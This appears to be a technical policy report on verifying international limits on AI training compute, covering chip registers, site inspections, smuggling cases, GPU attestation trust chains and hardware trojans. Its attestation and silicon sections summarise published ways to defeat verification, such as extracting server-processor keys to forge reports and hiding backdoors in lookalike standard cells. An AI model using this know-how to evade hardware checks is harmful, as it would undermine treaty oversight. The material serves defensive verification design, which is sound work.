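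Verification layers that rely on people have many possible sources in a large project. The authors counted 287 contributors in the published credits for GPT-4 and 1,254 in those for Gemini. These counts exclude most of the people who build and maintain data centres. The authors expect automation to reduce these numbers.

The tap and sensor layers both need trusted computers to analyse their data, so a compromised auditing environment could undermine both.

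*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) builds its proposal around such an environment. The proposal has two main parts: simple devices inside each data centre, made only for verification, and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and that can process secrets without revealing them. It deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which states can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover even that work.

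Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification for AI in weapons to remain limited even then.

The two designs from 2026 that monitor the wires tap them in different places. Cankaya and colleagues put the taps at the data centre's boundary, while *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* considers taps between servers, which would show more of the work.

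### The designs compared

| Design | Subgoals covered | New hardware | Works with existing chips? | What both sides must trust | Readiness | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | 1A, 1B and 2A on monitored chips; 2B through a register | Chips that enforce logging; auditing environment | Only those with suitable security features | Chipmaker, firmware signer, auditing environment | Needs research | Fake transcripts and exempt chips |
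| Wasil and colleagues | Mainly 2B; others with chip logs | None for most methods | Yes, for most methods | Inspectors and intelligence sources | Much of it usable now | Seeing what known chips compute |
| Scher and Thiergart | 2A and 2B; 1A and 1B with trusted computers | Cameras and slow external links | Yes | Inspectors and cameras | Counting now, the rest later | Training spread over many small groups |
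| FlexHEG | 1A, 1B and 2A; 2B if chips need a licence to run | Guarantee processor and enclosure for each device | Possibly, in one version | Designers, factories and their inspectors | Years away | One flaw shared by every device |
| Baker and colleagues | All four, several times over | None for three layers; taps, sensors and trusted computers for others | Yes, outside the on-chip layer | Different things in different layers | Staff-based layers first | The least protected subgoal |
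| Harack and colleagues | 1A, 1B and 2A; 2B partly through satellites and intelligence | Verification devices and a shared data centre | Probably | The devices and the shared data centre | A few years of serious effort | The shared data centre |
| Cankaya and colleagues | 1A and 2A | Optical splitters and recorders at the boundary | Yes | The optics | Needs development | Secret work whose results stay inside |
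| *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* | 1A and 2A | Taps between servers | In principle | The taps and their makers | Open engineering problem | Speed of the links |

No design makes much progress on 2B without a chip register, inspections or intelligence work, so a regime would still need one of these even with the best device for declared sites.

### Should both sides build hardware they trust?

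Supporters of new hardware want to see what happens inside the chip, because a meter or a camera gives only indirect evidence. Baker and colleagues expect checks from outside to leave significant margins of error. These matter most under a low limit, where a small error could conceal an entire run. A device close to the chip could also work continuously and report only the agreed facts, so the Prover would admit fewer foreign inspectors.

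Sceptics doubt that rival states can ever trust such a device. Commercial chips have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Engineers often cannot repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million H100 chips at $120 billion. Inspectors, cameras and glass fibres are easier to understand, and states could use them sooner.

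Physical access also has drawbacks. If states can spread training over many sites, inspectors may have to visit places with only 5,000 chips. A government may also refuse inspectors at a military data centre even if it accepts them at a commercial one.

Nearly every design needs some trusted computers to examine secret records, so the two camps are closer than this suggests. The main choice is how many of these computers to have and where to put them. Baker and colleagues describe a single guarded site where the Verifier supplies and operates the machines, while the Prover controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and checks what people carry out, so each side can rely largely on its own precautions.

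That arrangement would be much harder to repeat for millions of devices held by the Prover, which favours starting with one guarded site. But such a site can examine only the records that reach it, so a tap, sensor or guarantee processor in the Prover's data centres still has to show that the records are complete.

Scher and Thiergart include FlexHEG among the technologies that need an early start. They see access partly as a way to begin verification before better hardware is available.

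### Which pieces already exist

Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means working systems or prototypes exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research, those that "require R&D" have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear way to build them. Different versions of some mechanisms received different ratings.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Where it matters most |
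|---|---|---|
| Inspections of sites | Currently deployable | Shavit; Wasil; Scher and Thiergart |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection | Wasil; Baker |
| Chip register | Near-term | Every design that covers 2B |
| Limits on links between chips | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it | Scher and Thiergart |
| Proof of how a model was trained | Requires R&D | Shavit; Baker |
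| FLOP counting on the chip | Requires R&D | FlexHEG |
| Guarantee processor | Requires R&D | FlexHEG |
| Joint control by several governments | Speculative | FlexHEG licences |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty are also the least mature. Domestic regulators can use cloud companies' billing records and refuse service to customers who break the rules. A rival state has no such authority and needs stronger evidence. Four of the six mechanisms that Ansari places at the core of treaty verification still need R&D: FLOP counting, proof of training, FlexHEG and hardware off-switches.

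The other two are inspections and controls on the chip supply chain, and states can already use at least some forms of both. This supports Scher and Thiergart's case for starting with access, although inspectors cannot monitor continuously and rough power readings are not enough to identify a particular training run.

Ansari expects the most important new mechanisms to take six to eight years or more, including four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of less than two years covers only designing and testing one device to add to existing chips, so it does not directly contradict Ansari's. Ansari also warns that the opportunity may not last, because it is easier to impose a design on chipmakers while only a few companies can make advanced chips. In the more pessimistic scenario, that advantage fades by about 2032.

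The ratings are Ansari's own judgement, based on published sources without a formal survey of experts. Where the sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Secret government work may be further ahead.

### When each design is the better choice

If governments want an agreement within months and will open their data centres, Scher and Thiergart's approach is the best starting point. It suits a limit near 10^26 FLOP, where small isolated groups of chips pose little danger. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the Verifier would have to add checks on what each group of chips is doing.

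If one side refuses inspections, almost the only methods left are those that Wasil and colleagues list under national means. These methods can provide grounds for suspicion and help a state decide whether to sign any agreement, but they cannot confirm that a known data centre is following the rules.

Shavit's scheme suits a national regulator better than two rival states. A regulator can order companies to keep transcripts and punish those that refuse, and it may have good reason to trust the chipmaker. It would still need chips with the right security features and a better test for fake transcripts.

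FlexHEG is attractive when the parties expect their agreement to last for decades and the limit is too low to check with outside measurements. They would also need to supervise the factories together. Two blocs that can each make their own guarantee processor are best placed to use it, because neither has to rely on the other's assurances.

Harack and colleagues' design is more suitable if the agreement has to cover secret government work and the parties can spend several years preparing. They would also need to find a place for the shared data centre and a way for both to check it. If they cannot agree on any processor to put inside the Prover's sites, taps at the boundary are the better choice there, provided the main concern is a secret model leaving the site rather than being used inside it.

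The six layers are justified when missing one violation would be disastrous. Baker and colleagues' plan also lets states start with whistleblowers and interviews and add machines as they become ready. For a smaller agreement, such as confirming that one declared model passed a safety test, most of the layers would be unnecessary, and a single auditing environment might be enough.

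## Counting the chips and inspecting the sites

Every check on what chips are doing depends on knowing how many there are and where they are. Compute accounting at the example site starts from 100,000 chips, so if the site held 105,000, the extra 5,000 could run all year without leaving a gap in the accounts. The physical layer supplies the count, and its inspectors also confirm that the taps, meters and seals are still in place.

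Export controls have shown how easily chips go missing. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025, enough to fill the example site four times. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee he believed the smuggling was real. Huang wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that no company can stop it alone.

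### From declaration to destruction

To keep a reliable count, the Verifier has to follow each chip from the factory until its destruction.

| Step | What it reveals | What it misses | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration | The chips and sites the Prover admits to | Anything the Prover leaves out | Sales records, satellites or insiders point to another site |
| 2. Register | Where each chip should be and who answers for it | False or outdated entries | One serial number appears at two sites |
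| 3. Tracking from the factory | Whether new chips reach declared sites | Chips made before tracking began | More chips leave the factory than arrive |
| 4. Baseline count | Whether the declared chips are present | Good dummies; other buildings | A server will not start, or a chip cannot sign |
| 5. Cameras and access control | Whether anyone has added, moved or opened hardware | What the chips compute | A gap in the footage or an unexplained entry |
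| 6. Random and challenge inspections | False records at known sites; chips at suspected ones | Sites nobody suspects | A mismatch, or a refusal to open the door |
| 7. Verified destruction | Whether a chip has left the stock for good | A working chip swapped for scrap | A "destroyed" serial number turns up again |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give each state 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and how they connect. The state would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval, and inspectors could watch the move. The draft leaves out smaller clusters because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, even using fast 8-bit arithmetic.

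New chips are easier to track than old ones. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips. They propose that inspectors at these factories audit the stock, interview staff and check that the factory has the capacity it claims. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need. The Verifier could therefore compare memory deliveries with chip production to get a second estimate of a factory's output.

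Chips are harder to track after they leave the factory, because they may pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before anyone switches them on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, which gives each company a reason to check its customers. But Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate the effectiveness of document checks as low, since smugglers can forge papers and hide behind obscure companies. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips built by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Even accurate sales records may not show where a rack goes after the sale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*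 (2025) warns that such records may become "symbolic rather than operational" without routine checks.

### Counting machines that may be fake

Before a visit, inspectors need the inventory, a map of the racks, the delivery records and the names of the staff who will accompany them. On site, they check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the register.

Reading labels isn't enough, as a criminal case in the United States shows. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* reports that prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. The real servers had allegedly left for China, and thousands of dummies had replaced them in a warehouse. According to Fortune (2026), two men allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels and move them to the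 dummies' boxes. Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed them, yet the dummies later fooled auditors from the US Department of Commerce. Cameras help a Verifier only if it receives the footage and has someone to watch it.

Inspectors would therefore have to switch some machines on. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then having a sample of running chips sign a report, which a dummy chip cannot do. The inspector still has to confirm that the signature comes from the machine in the room.

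The owner could also bring chips to the inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald propose picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one study of 1,056 chips. At the example site that would be 450 chips a year, so a few dozen requests would add little work. The method suits export controls, which are concerned with whether a chip is still in the right country. It proves less under a treaty, because the Prover could fetch the chip from a hidden site a few hours' drive away.

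### Keeping the count between visits

Once inspectors have a count they trust, they need to know about every chip that enters or leaves. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe a precedent at Votkinsk, a Soviet missile factory. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory and watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Scher and Thiergart propose similar joint monitoring of data centre entrances.

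Inside the building, the cameras should point at the chips. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of at least one other, so that anyone who covers one is seen by another. They also worry that AI-generated video could replace a live feed. During a remote inspection, the inspector can ask staff to do something unexpected, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. A laser scanner that detects movement around the racks would give a cheater a second kind of system to deceive.

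Random inspections check the register against the chips at declared sites, while challenge inspections let the Verifier visit a place it suspects. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any registered cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. That may be too slow to interrupt a short training run, but 10,000 chips fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, and a Prover would struggle to remove them all in that time without leaving traces.

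A site's refusal to allow inspection is a warning, but it does not prove a violation. Megaspeed, a data-centre operator, resisted inspection of some equipment, and Nvidia stopped supplying it in June 2025, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, nevertheless testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. A treaty should state in advance how long a site may delay an inspection and what happens if it never admits the inspectors, or the parties will have to negotiate over each refusal.

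A Prover could slowly build a secret stock of chips by pretending to destroy them. The draft treaty counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. If the Prover at the example site replaced 450 chips a year and handed over falsely labelled scrap in place of the old ones, it would have 2,250 hidden chips after five years. Those could perform more than 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, the amount each set of checks is supposed to detect. A broken chip cannot sign a report, so inspectors would have to open a sample and check that the right silicon is inside.

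### Where enforcement breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the whole task into three problems:

- Monitored chips could escape control and do forbidden work.
- New chips could go to unmonitored sites.
- Existing chips could stay hidden when the agreement begins.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two problems to remain manageable as the compute limit falls. In the worst case, authorities could cut the power to a monitored site or stop the production of new chips, since so few companies can make them. This assumes the authorities want to enforce the rules. They do not examine how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement, which is also the hardest case for the first two problems.

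They find that enforcement fails first at the third problem. The research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites holding about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15 per cent. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million have no traced owner, including 1.12 million attributed to China as a whole.

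Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very loose, because a million of the example chips working together would reach 10^26 FLOP in about three days.

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as the site shrinks.

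| H100-class chips | Power | Typical cooling | Why it does or doesn't stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them too |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small units serving a 12-metre container | Looks like ordinary air conditioning |

The 10 MW threshold rests on a single analysis. Its software recognized every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it. The largest of those four drew only 3.2 MW, so the sample cannot show where between 3.2 and 10 MW detection starts to fail. Intelligence agencies may be better at detecting data centres than this software.

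The problem also gets worse with time. The draft treaty cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, about 1,100 chips could do what 10,000 do now, and they would fit in a building that satellites could not identify. The best time to find hidden chips is therefore at the start. If the Verifier tracks all new production from then on, the hidden stock at least cannot grow.

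Baker and colleagues suggest consulting the companies that supply data centres with specialized components other than chips. Their sales records could reveal a hidden site even if its chips were smuggled.

### Who should inspect

Two teams studied who carried out inspections under past treaties, using an Uppsala University database of 99 verified compliance mechanisms (treaty procedures for checking compliance) in agreements from 1959 to 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues report in *Who Watches?* that the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral treaties. In multilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 53 per cent of cases, a body created by the treaty did the inspecting in 26 per cent, and an existing outside body did it in 21 per cent.

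Inspectors from institutions also more often had the right to look around a whole area, while states inspecting each other tended to examine particular items in depth. An AI regime needs both, because an inspector who may only examine listed chips will never find unlisted ones elsewhere on the site. Institutions handled 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, but only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

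These figures show how states arranged inspections, not how many violations the inspectors caught. They support using an institution for a treaty with many members, since hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to organise. They are not evidence that two rivals would trust an institution more than their own inspectors.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international inspectorate with three layers. A monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with data that operators volunteer. Inspectors would visit sites after an anomaly, at a state's request or on a routine schedule. Certain anomalies would also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because states have often been unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

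The automatic trigger is the most valuable part of this proposal. In the draft treaty, an executive council approves challenge inspections by consensus. The council would start with the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. But nobody has worked out which anomalies should trigger an inspection. If the threshold is too low, inspectors will spend their time visiting aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines, which also draw power around the clock.

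The monitoring network is a weaker basis for verification, because the operators of a hidden site won't report data and a state that controls its power companies can alter their records. For the hardest case, inspections at declared sites should be routine from the start, rather than beginning only after the network detects something suspicious.

Staffing is another difficulty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare the $80,000 to $130,000 a year that international inspectors earn with the $500,000 to $3 million that senior AI engineers may earn. But counting chips and examining seals doesn't require such engineers, so an inspectorate could start with technicians and hire a few specialists for the electronic layers.

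Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing AI labs and prepare an international inspectorate for later. This would build experience, but it would give a rival state little assurance if the government were helping its labs cheat. China and the United States would probably do better to each send their own inspectors and have a joint technical body keep the register, which is close to what the draft treaty proposes.

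### What the electronic layers need from inspectors

A tap or meter can work perfectly and still miss a violation if the Prover has routed data or power around it. Inspectors first have to trace every data line that leaves the building, because one untapped fibre running at 100 gigabits per second could carry out a 200-gigabyte model in 16 seconds. If the agreement limits the links between groups of chips, they must also look for cables that join two groups. They then have to trace the power supply, including any generators and batteries that could power chips without going through the meter.

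Inspectors next compare the seal and casing of each enclosure with photographs from the day of installation. They check that each tap or sensor is the device they installed, in the same position and running the same software. Baker and colleagues would also check that the data centre has no hidden rooms. One way is to measure the building from outside and compare the measurements with the floor plan.

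Inspectors should also check the records of who entered the site against other evidence. For example, if a record shows that a technician spent six hours at one rack, it should match a repair order and the camera footage. Searching people at the door matters as much as checking the fibres, since a 200-gigabyte model fits on a memory card. The Prover will want the inspectors searched too, because they could steal a model in the same way.

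### What inspectors can learn without seeing secrets

Most of this work reveals nothing about the Prover's models, because an inspector can read a serial number, follow a cable or examine a seal without looking at any code or data. The chips can finish their jobs and clear their memory before anyone requests a signed report from them.

The inspection records are more sensitive, since a rack map shows how the Prover has built its cluster. Avellar and Grunewald want photographs marked with the time and place, but the draft treaty bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices away from a training site. One compromise would be to lock the photographs in an on-site safe that neither side can open alone.

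The Prover could also keep most of the register private by sending the Verifier a commitment to each entry and revealing only the entries that inspectors select. But the Verifier would then need an auditing environment to search the whole register for chips listed twice.

The INF Treaty is a precedent for answering a narrow question about a secret object. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that the treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried a different arrangement of warheads. Verification relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could check. No comparable measurement exists for AI, so inspectors still need evidence from the chip or from devices around it to learn what the chip is computing.

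## Deciding whose word a chip's attestation rests on

Nvidia's H100 can already sign a report on its own state. Nvidia designed this feature for cloud customers who process secret data on other people's machines. Using it to verify a treaty would be harder, because the party under suspicion would own the chip.

### One report, from the factory to the verdict

Nvidia has published only outlines of how the feature works. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructed it from patents, talks, the open part of the driver software and experiments on H100s. If the Verifier wants a report from one chip at the example site, the process runs as follows:

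1. While making the chip, the manufacturer burns a secret identity key into its fuses, which nobody can rewrite. Every chip has a different key, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it. Nvidia signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia device.
2. When the chip starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. On some boards, a separate security chip made by Microchip helps with the first check.
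3. The chip measures some of its security settings and derives a second key, the attestation key, from the results. It uses the identity key to certify this new key.
4. The chip signs a report with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each containing the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
5. The Verifier's software follows five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
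6. The software downloads Nvidia's signed list of approved hashes and compares it with the report. One mismatch is enough to fail the chip.

Customers can do the last two steps on their own machines or leave them to a cloud service, according to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*. The cloud service returns a signed verdict, but Nvidia collects the IP address and unique identity of each chip it checks. Nvidia announced that all its attestation services would require an account and an access key from 15 August 2025.

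A Chinese data centre that used the service would therefore tell an American company which chips it had, and the US government might order the company to close the account. A treaty body could avoid most of these problems by storing the approved hashes and making the comparison itself. It would still need up-to-date information on revoked certificates, or it would keep accepting keys that Nvidia knew were stolen. The parties would also have to agree on how to treat uncertain results. For example, Nvidia's *GPU Claims* includes a warning for certificates that the company has put on hold, and the treaty should specify whether a chip with that warning passes.

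A pass still doesn't show what jobs the chip has run. If the parties wanted the chips to log their work, as Shavit proposed, the approved firmware would have to do the logging, and the logs would be no more trustworthy than the people and companies behind the attestation report.

### Who could make a false report pass

The table lists those people and companies for an H100. The last column matters as much as the names, because some failures would falsify one chip's report and others would falsify the reports of every chip in the world.

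| Stage | Who must be honest and competent | Government with most power over them | What one failure could falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and the firms that supply parts of the design | United States | Every chip of that design |
| Fabrication | TSMC and whoever handles the design files and masks | Taiwan | Every chip made from an altered mask |
| Identity key | Staff and equipment that load and certify the keys | The country where the plant stands | Every chip that passes through the plant |
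| Start-up | Firmware authors and holders of the signing key | United States | Every chip that accepts the firmware |
| Certificates | Nvidia's certificate authorities | United States | Any number of invented chips |
| Approved hashes and revocation | Nvidia's online services | United States | Every check that uses the services |
| Host processor | Intel or AMD | United States | Every accelerator attached to a compromised server |
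| Daily operation | The site's owner and staff | The Prover's own state | Every chip they can tamper with |

An attacker who extracts the identity key from one H100 can forge reports for that chip only. To disguise 10,000 chips, the Prover would need 10,000 extracted keys, whereas someone who copied a certificate authority's signing key could certify 10,000 new ones. The Verifier can limit this danger by recording each chip's public key in the register when the chip leaves the factory, so that a key created later will not match.

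Nvidia's documents for a network switch show that several places can hold a signing key. Nvidia manages the root key centrally and keeps a second authority at its headquarters. Each manufacturing facility has its own authority, which certifies individual devices. The H100's certificate chain also includes a certificate for the authority that provisions the chips.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether all these parties have done their work well. Gu and colleagues scanned the control registers of an H100 in its protected mode, reading about 4.2 million positions. Nearly all returned zero, as they should when the chip is hiding its registers from the server's owner. But 1,042 returned other values, and Nvidia has not published what most of its registers do. Nvidia's patents and one of its talks also differ on which processor inside the chip produces the attestation report. The difference probably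 doesn't affect security, since the chip has to rely on both processors, but an inspector from a rival state would want to know which one it is.

The two sides of a treaty would also get very different assurance from the same report. If China runs the H100s, the United States has good reason to trust Nvidia's certificates and mainly has to worry about what China can do to the chips in its possession. If the United States runs them, China has to trust an American company for the design, firmware, certificates and approved hashes, and an American owner also holds the chips, so a valid report would give China almost no assurance. With Chinese-designed chips, the positions are reversed.

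China has already publicly expressed distrust of Nvidia's chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors, but an attestation report signed by Nvidia would be unlikely to convince China of this.

### What the 2025 attacks showed

An H100 can use its protected mode only with a confidential virtual machine, an isolated and encrypted part of an Intel or AMD server processor. The virtual machine configures the H100 and checks its report. Gu, Valdez and colleagues warn in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) that anyone who compromises the virtual machine effectively undermines the H100's protections too.

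Three attacks published in 2025 compromised the server processor, and all of them required physical access. WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel (2025) lists its third-generation Xeon processors as affected. TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published a few weeks later, also worked on the newer DDR5. It exposed Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons, its Xeon 6 processors and AMD's latest protections. The equipment for TEE.fail costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek.

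The researchers extracted the secret keys that the server processors use to sign their own attestations. With those keys, they could also defeat Nvidia's protections and run AI jobs "without any TEE protections", they told The Hacker News (2025). (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected area that attestation is supposed to verify.) They did this without extracting a key from the Nvidia chip.

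Intel said TEE.fail did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its protections. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations. A regime that starts with servers already in use should assume that their owners can obtain these keys.

The weakness comes partly from how verifiers combine the two reports. Intel offers a service that checks a server processor and an Nvidia chip together. It collects independent evidence from each, checks the processor's evidence itself, forwards the rest to Nvidia, and includes Nvidia's verdict in its own. Both parts can be valid even if the two devices have never worked together. A Prover with a stolen processor key could therefore forge a report from a nonexistent protected server and combine it with a genuine report from an H100.

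The two reports should therefore refer to each other, and the Verifier also has to rule out answers relayed from another building. The register should list the server processors as well as the AI chips. Concealing 10,000 chips would involve 1,250 servers, and the Verifier would notice if the same processor's key kept appearing in reports for all of them.

Vendors understandably exclude many physical attacks. A cloud customer mainly fears hackers and dishonest administrators, and a cloud company that took its own servers apart to steal from customers would risk its business. Under a treaty, however, the chips' owner would normally have the tools and time for such attacks. The Prover has constant access to the chips and can call on national laboratories. As Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, it can also rehearse an attack in secret on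 copies of the equipment and use it on the real site only when it works reliably.

The H100's defences assume that nobody will open the chip's package, so Nvidia left the memory inside unencrypted. Gu and colleagues describe opening the package as technically difficult, with a high chance of destroying the chip, but a state can afford many failures. The replacement costs given by Baker and colleagues imply $30,000 per chip, so ruining 100 chips would cost $3 million. The example site already replaces about 450 faulty chips a year, so the ruined ones would not stand out by their number. Inspectors who certify the destruction of broken chips should check whether someone has already opened them.

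### Changes hidden in the silicon

Someone at the designer or the foundry could also build a weakness into the chip. A hardware trojan is a deliberate change to a chip's circuits that might leak a key or give an attacker extra privileges. It can stay dormant until it receives a particular signal, so ordinary testing may miss it, and no software update can remove it. Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers note in *Integrity at Every Link* that nobody has conclusively documented a hardware trojan in practice. The evidence comes from laboratories, but a state that had planted a trojan would have good reason to keep it secret.

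Analysts can look for trojans by grinding and etching a chip, photographing it with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the design. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) examined how much such images can reveal, using published pictures of four chips made with 90 to 28 nanometre processes (smaller numbers mean finer circuits). Designers build such chips from a library of standard cells, small blocks that each perform one simple logical operation. In all four libraries, the researchers found cells that do different things but look the same from the back of the chip. Most of these pairs are opposites. For example, one cell passes a signal on unchanged, while its lookalike swaps 1s and 0s.

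Dorschel and colleagues swapped cells of this kind to design a backdoor for Ibex, an open-source processor core. The backdoor gives an attacker privileges the processor should refuse, and the change would not show up in images like those they studied. One person with access to the design files on their way to production could make the change, and the rest of the foundry would manufacture the altered chip without noticing.

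Microscopy still catches less careful tampering. An earlier team had swapped cells in the four chips as a test, and the new comparison method found every swap, although it also raised false alarms. Once designers know which cells to leave out, they can avoid the lookalike pairs with little effect on the chip's size or speed. But the 28-nanometre library had markedly more of these pairs than the older libraries, and AI chips use far finer processes, so they will be even harder to inspect if the trend continues.

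A dishonest foundry could change what a circuit does without swapping cells or changing the circuit's shape. It could do this by altering the dopants, the impurities that determine how each region of silicon conducts electricity. Some imaging techniques can show dopants, but Dorschel and colleagues expect good images of a whole chip to be expensive and difficult to obtain. They limited their study to swapped cells because they see no practical defence against a foundry that can do anything it likes.

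The microscopy also destroys the chip, so nobody can use a chip after examining it this way. Methods that leave the chip intact either need a particle accelerator or show less detail. Comparing the images with the design is difficult too, because the design starts out as code that describes what the circuits should do. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against that code as an open research problem.

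Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a survey of the whole production process. They find that no single technique gives enough protection between design and finished chip, and they recommend combining several and applying the strictest checks to the chips whose failure would do the most harm. Neutral organisations would carry out the verification, using methods that let manufacturers share data without revealing trade secrets. At the example site, the paper's approach would favour thoroughly examining a few thousand small security chips over trying to do the same for 100,000 accelerators.

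### Shared chips or separate ones

The shared security chip that Aarne and Petrie propose could build on OpenTitan or Caliptra, open designs that anyone can examine. Both projects have limited resources, and governments could easily give them more. Chipmakers usually hurry products to market, so a slower design process with outside reviewers could also produce a more secure chip than the ones on sale.

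An open design helps with the first row of the table but not with most of the others. In the process described by CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, factory test equipment still programs the fuses, gets a certificate request from the chip and passes it to a separate signing module, which endorses the chip's identity. Everyone who relies on the chip later has to trust that equipment and whoever controls the module.

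The parties could at least share the power to issue certificates. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the BlueField-3 network card has room for customers' certificate chains alongside Nvidia's own. If AI chips offered the same option, a treaty body could add its certificate after inspecting each chip, and a valid report would then need both certificates. This would end Nvidia's sole control over which chips count as genuine, but it would not help if the factory had kept copies of the chips' secret keys.

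Joint production would address more rows of the table but cost more. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing staff from each bloc at every facility, installing cameras and running background checks on employees. Some machines would make only the approved design unless an international representative authorised a change. Each chip would go to a randomly chosen test centre, independent of the manufacturer, and then to a randomly chosen customer, so that a cheater could not arrange to buy a compromised batch.

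Their plan to test one finished device in a thousand would almost certainly expose 10,000 compromised chips if the tests detect every one they examine. About ten of those chips would end up in the sample. If the inspectors image all ten and can recognise half of the compromised chips, the chance of discovery is still 99 per cent. If they can recognise only one in a hundred, it falls to about 10 per cent. With a perfect lookalike, the chance is zero however large the sample. If a mask has been altered, every chip made from it carries the trojan, so discovery depends on whether the change is visible in an image, and imaging more than one chip doesn't help. Money spent on better imaging, or on keeping lookalike cells out of the design, may therefore do more good than money spent on testing additional chips.

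If rivals cannot agree on one chip, Aarne and Petrie propose falling back on the pair of processors described earlier, one from each bloc. They suggest that the extra chip might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 to 10 per cent of the cost of the AI chip. At $30,000 per AI chip, the increase would be about $150 million for the example site. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the pair, provided the blocs do not conspire. *A Touch of Evil* (2017) applies similar redundancy to cryptographic hardware, spreading the work over many chips so that some can be malicious without exposing the secret key. An attestation scheme could similarly require a Chinese-made and an American-made chip to sign each report jointly.

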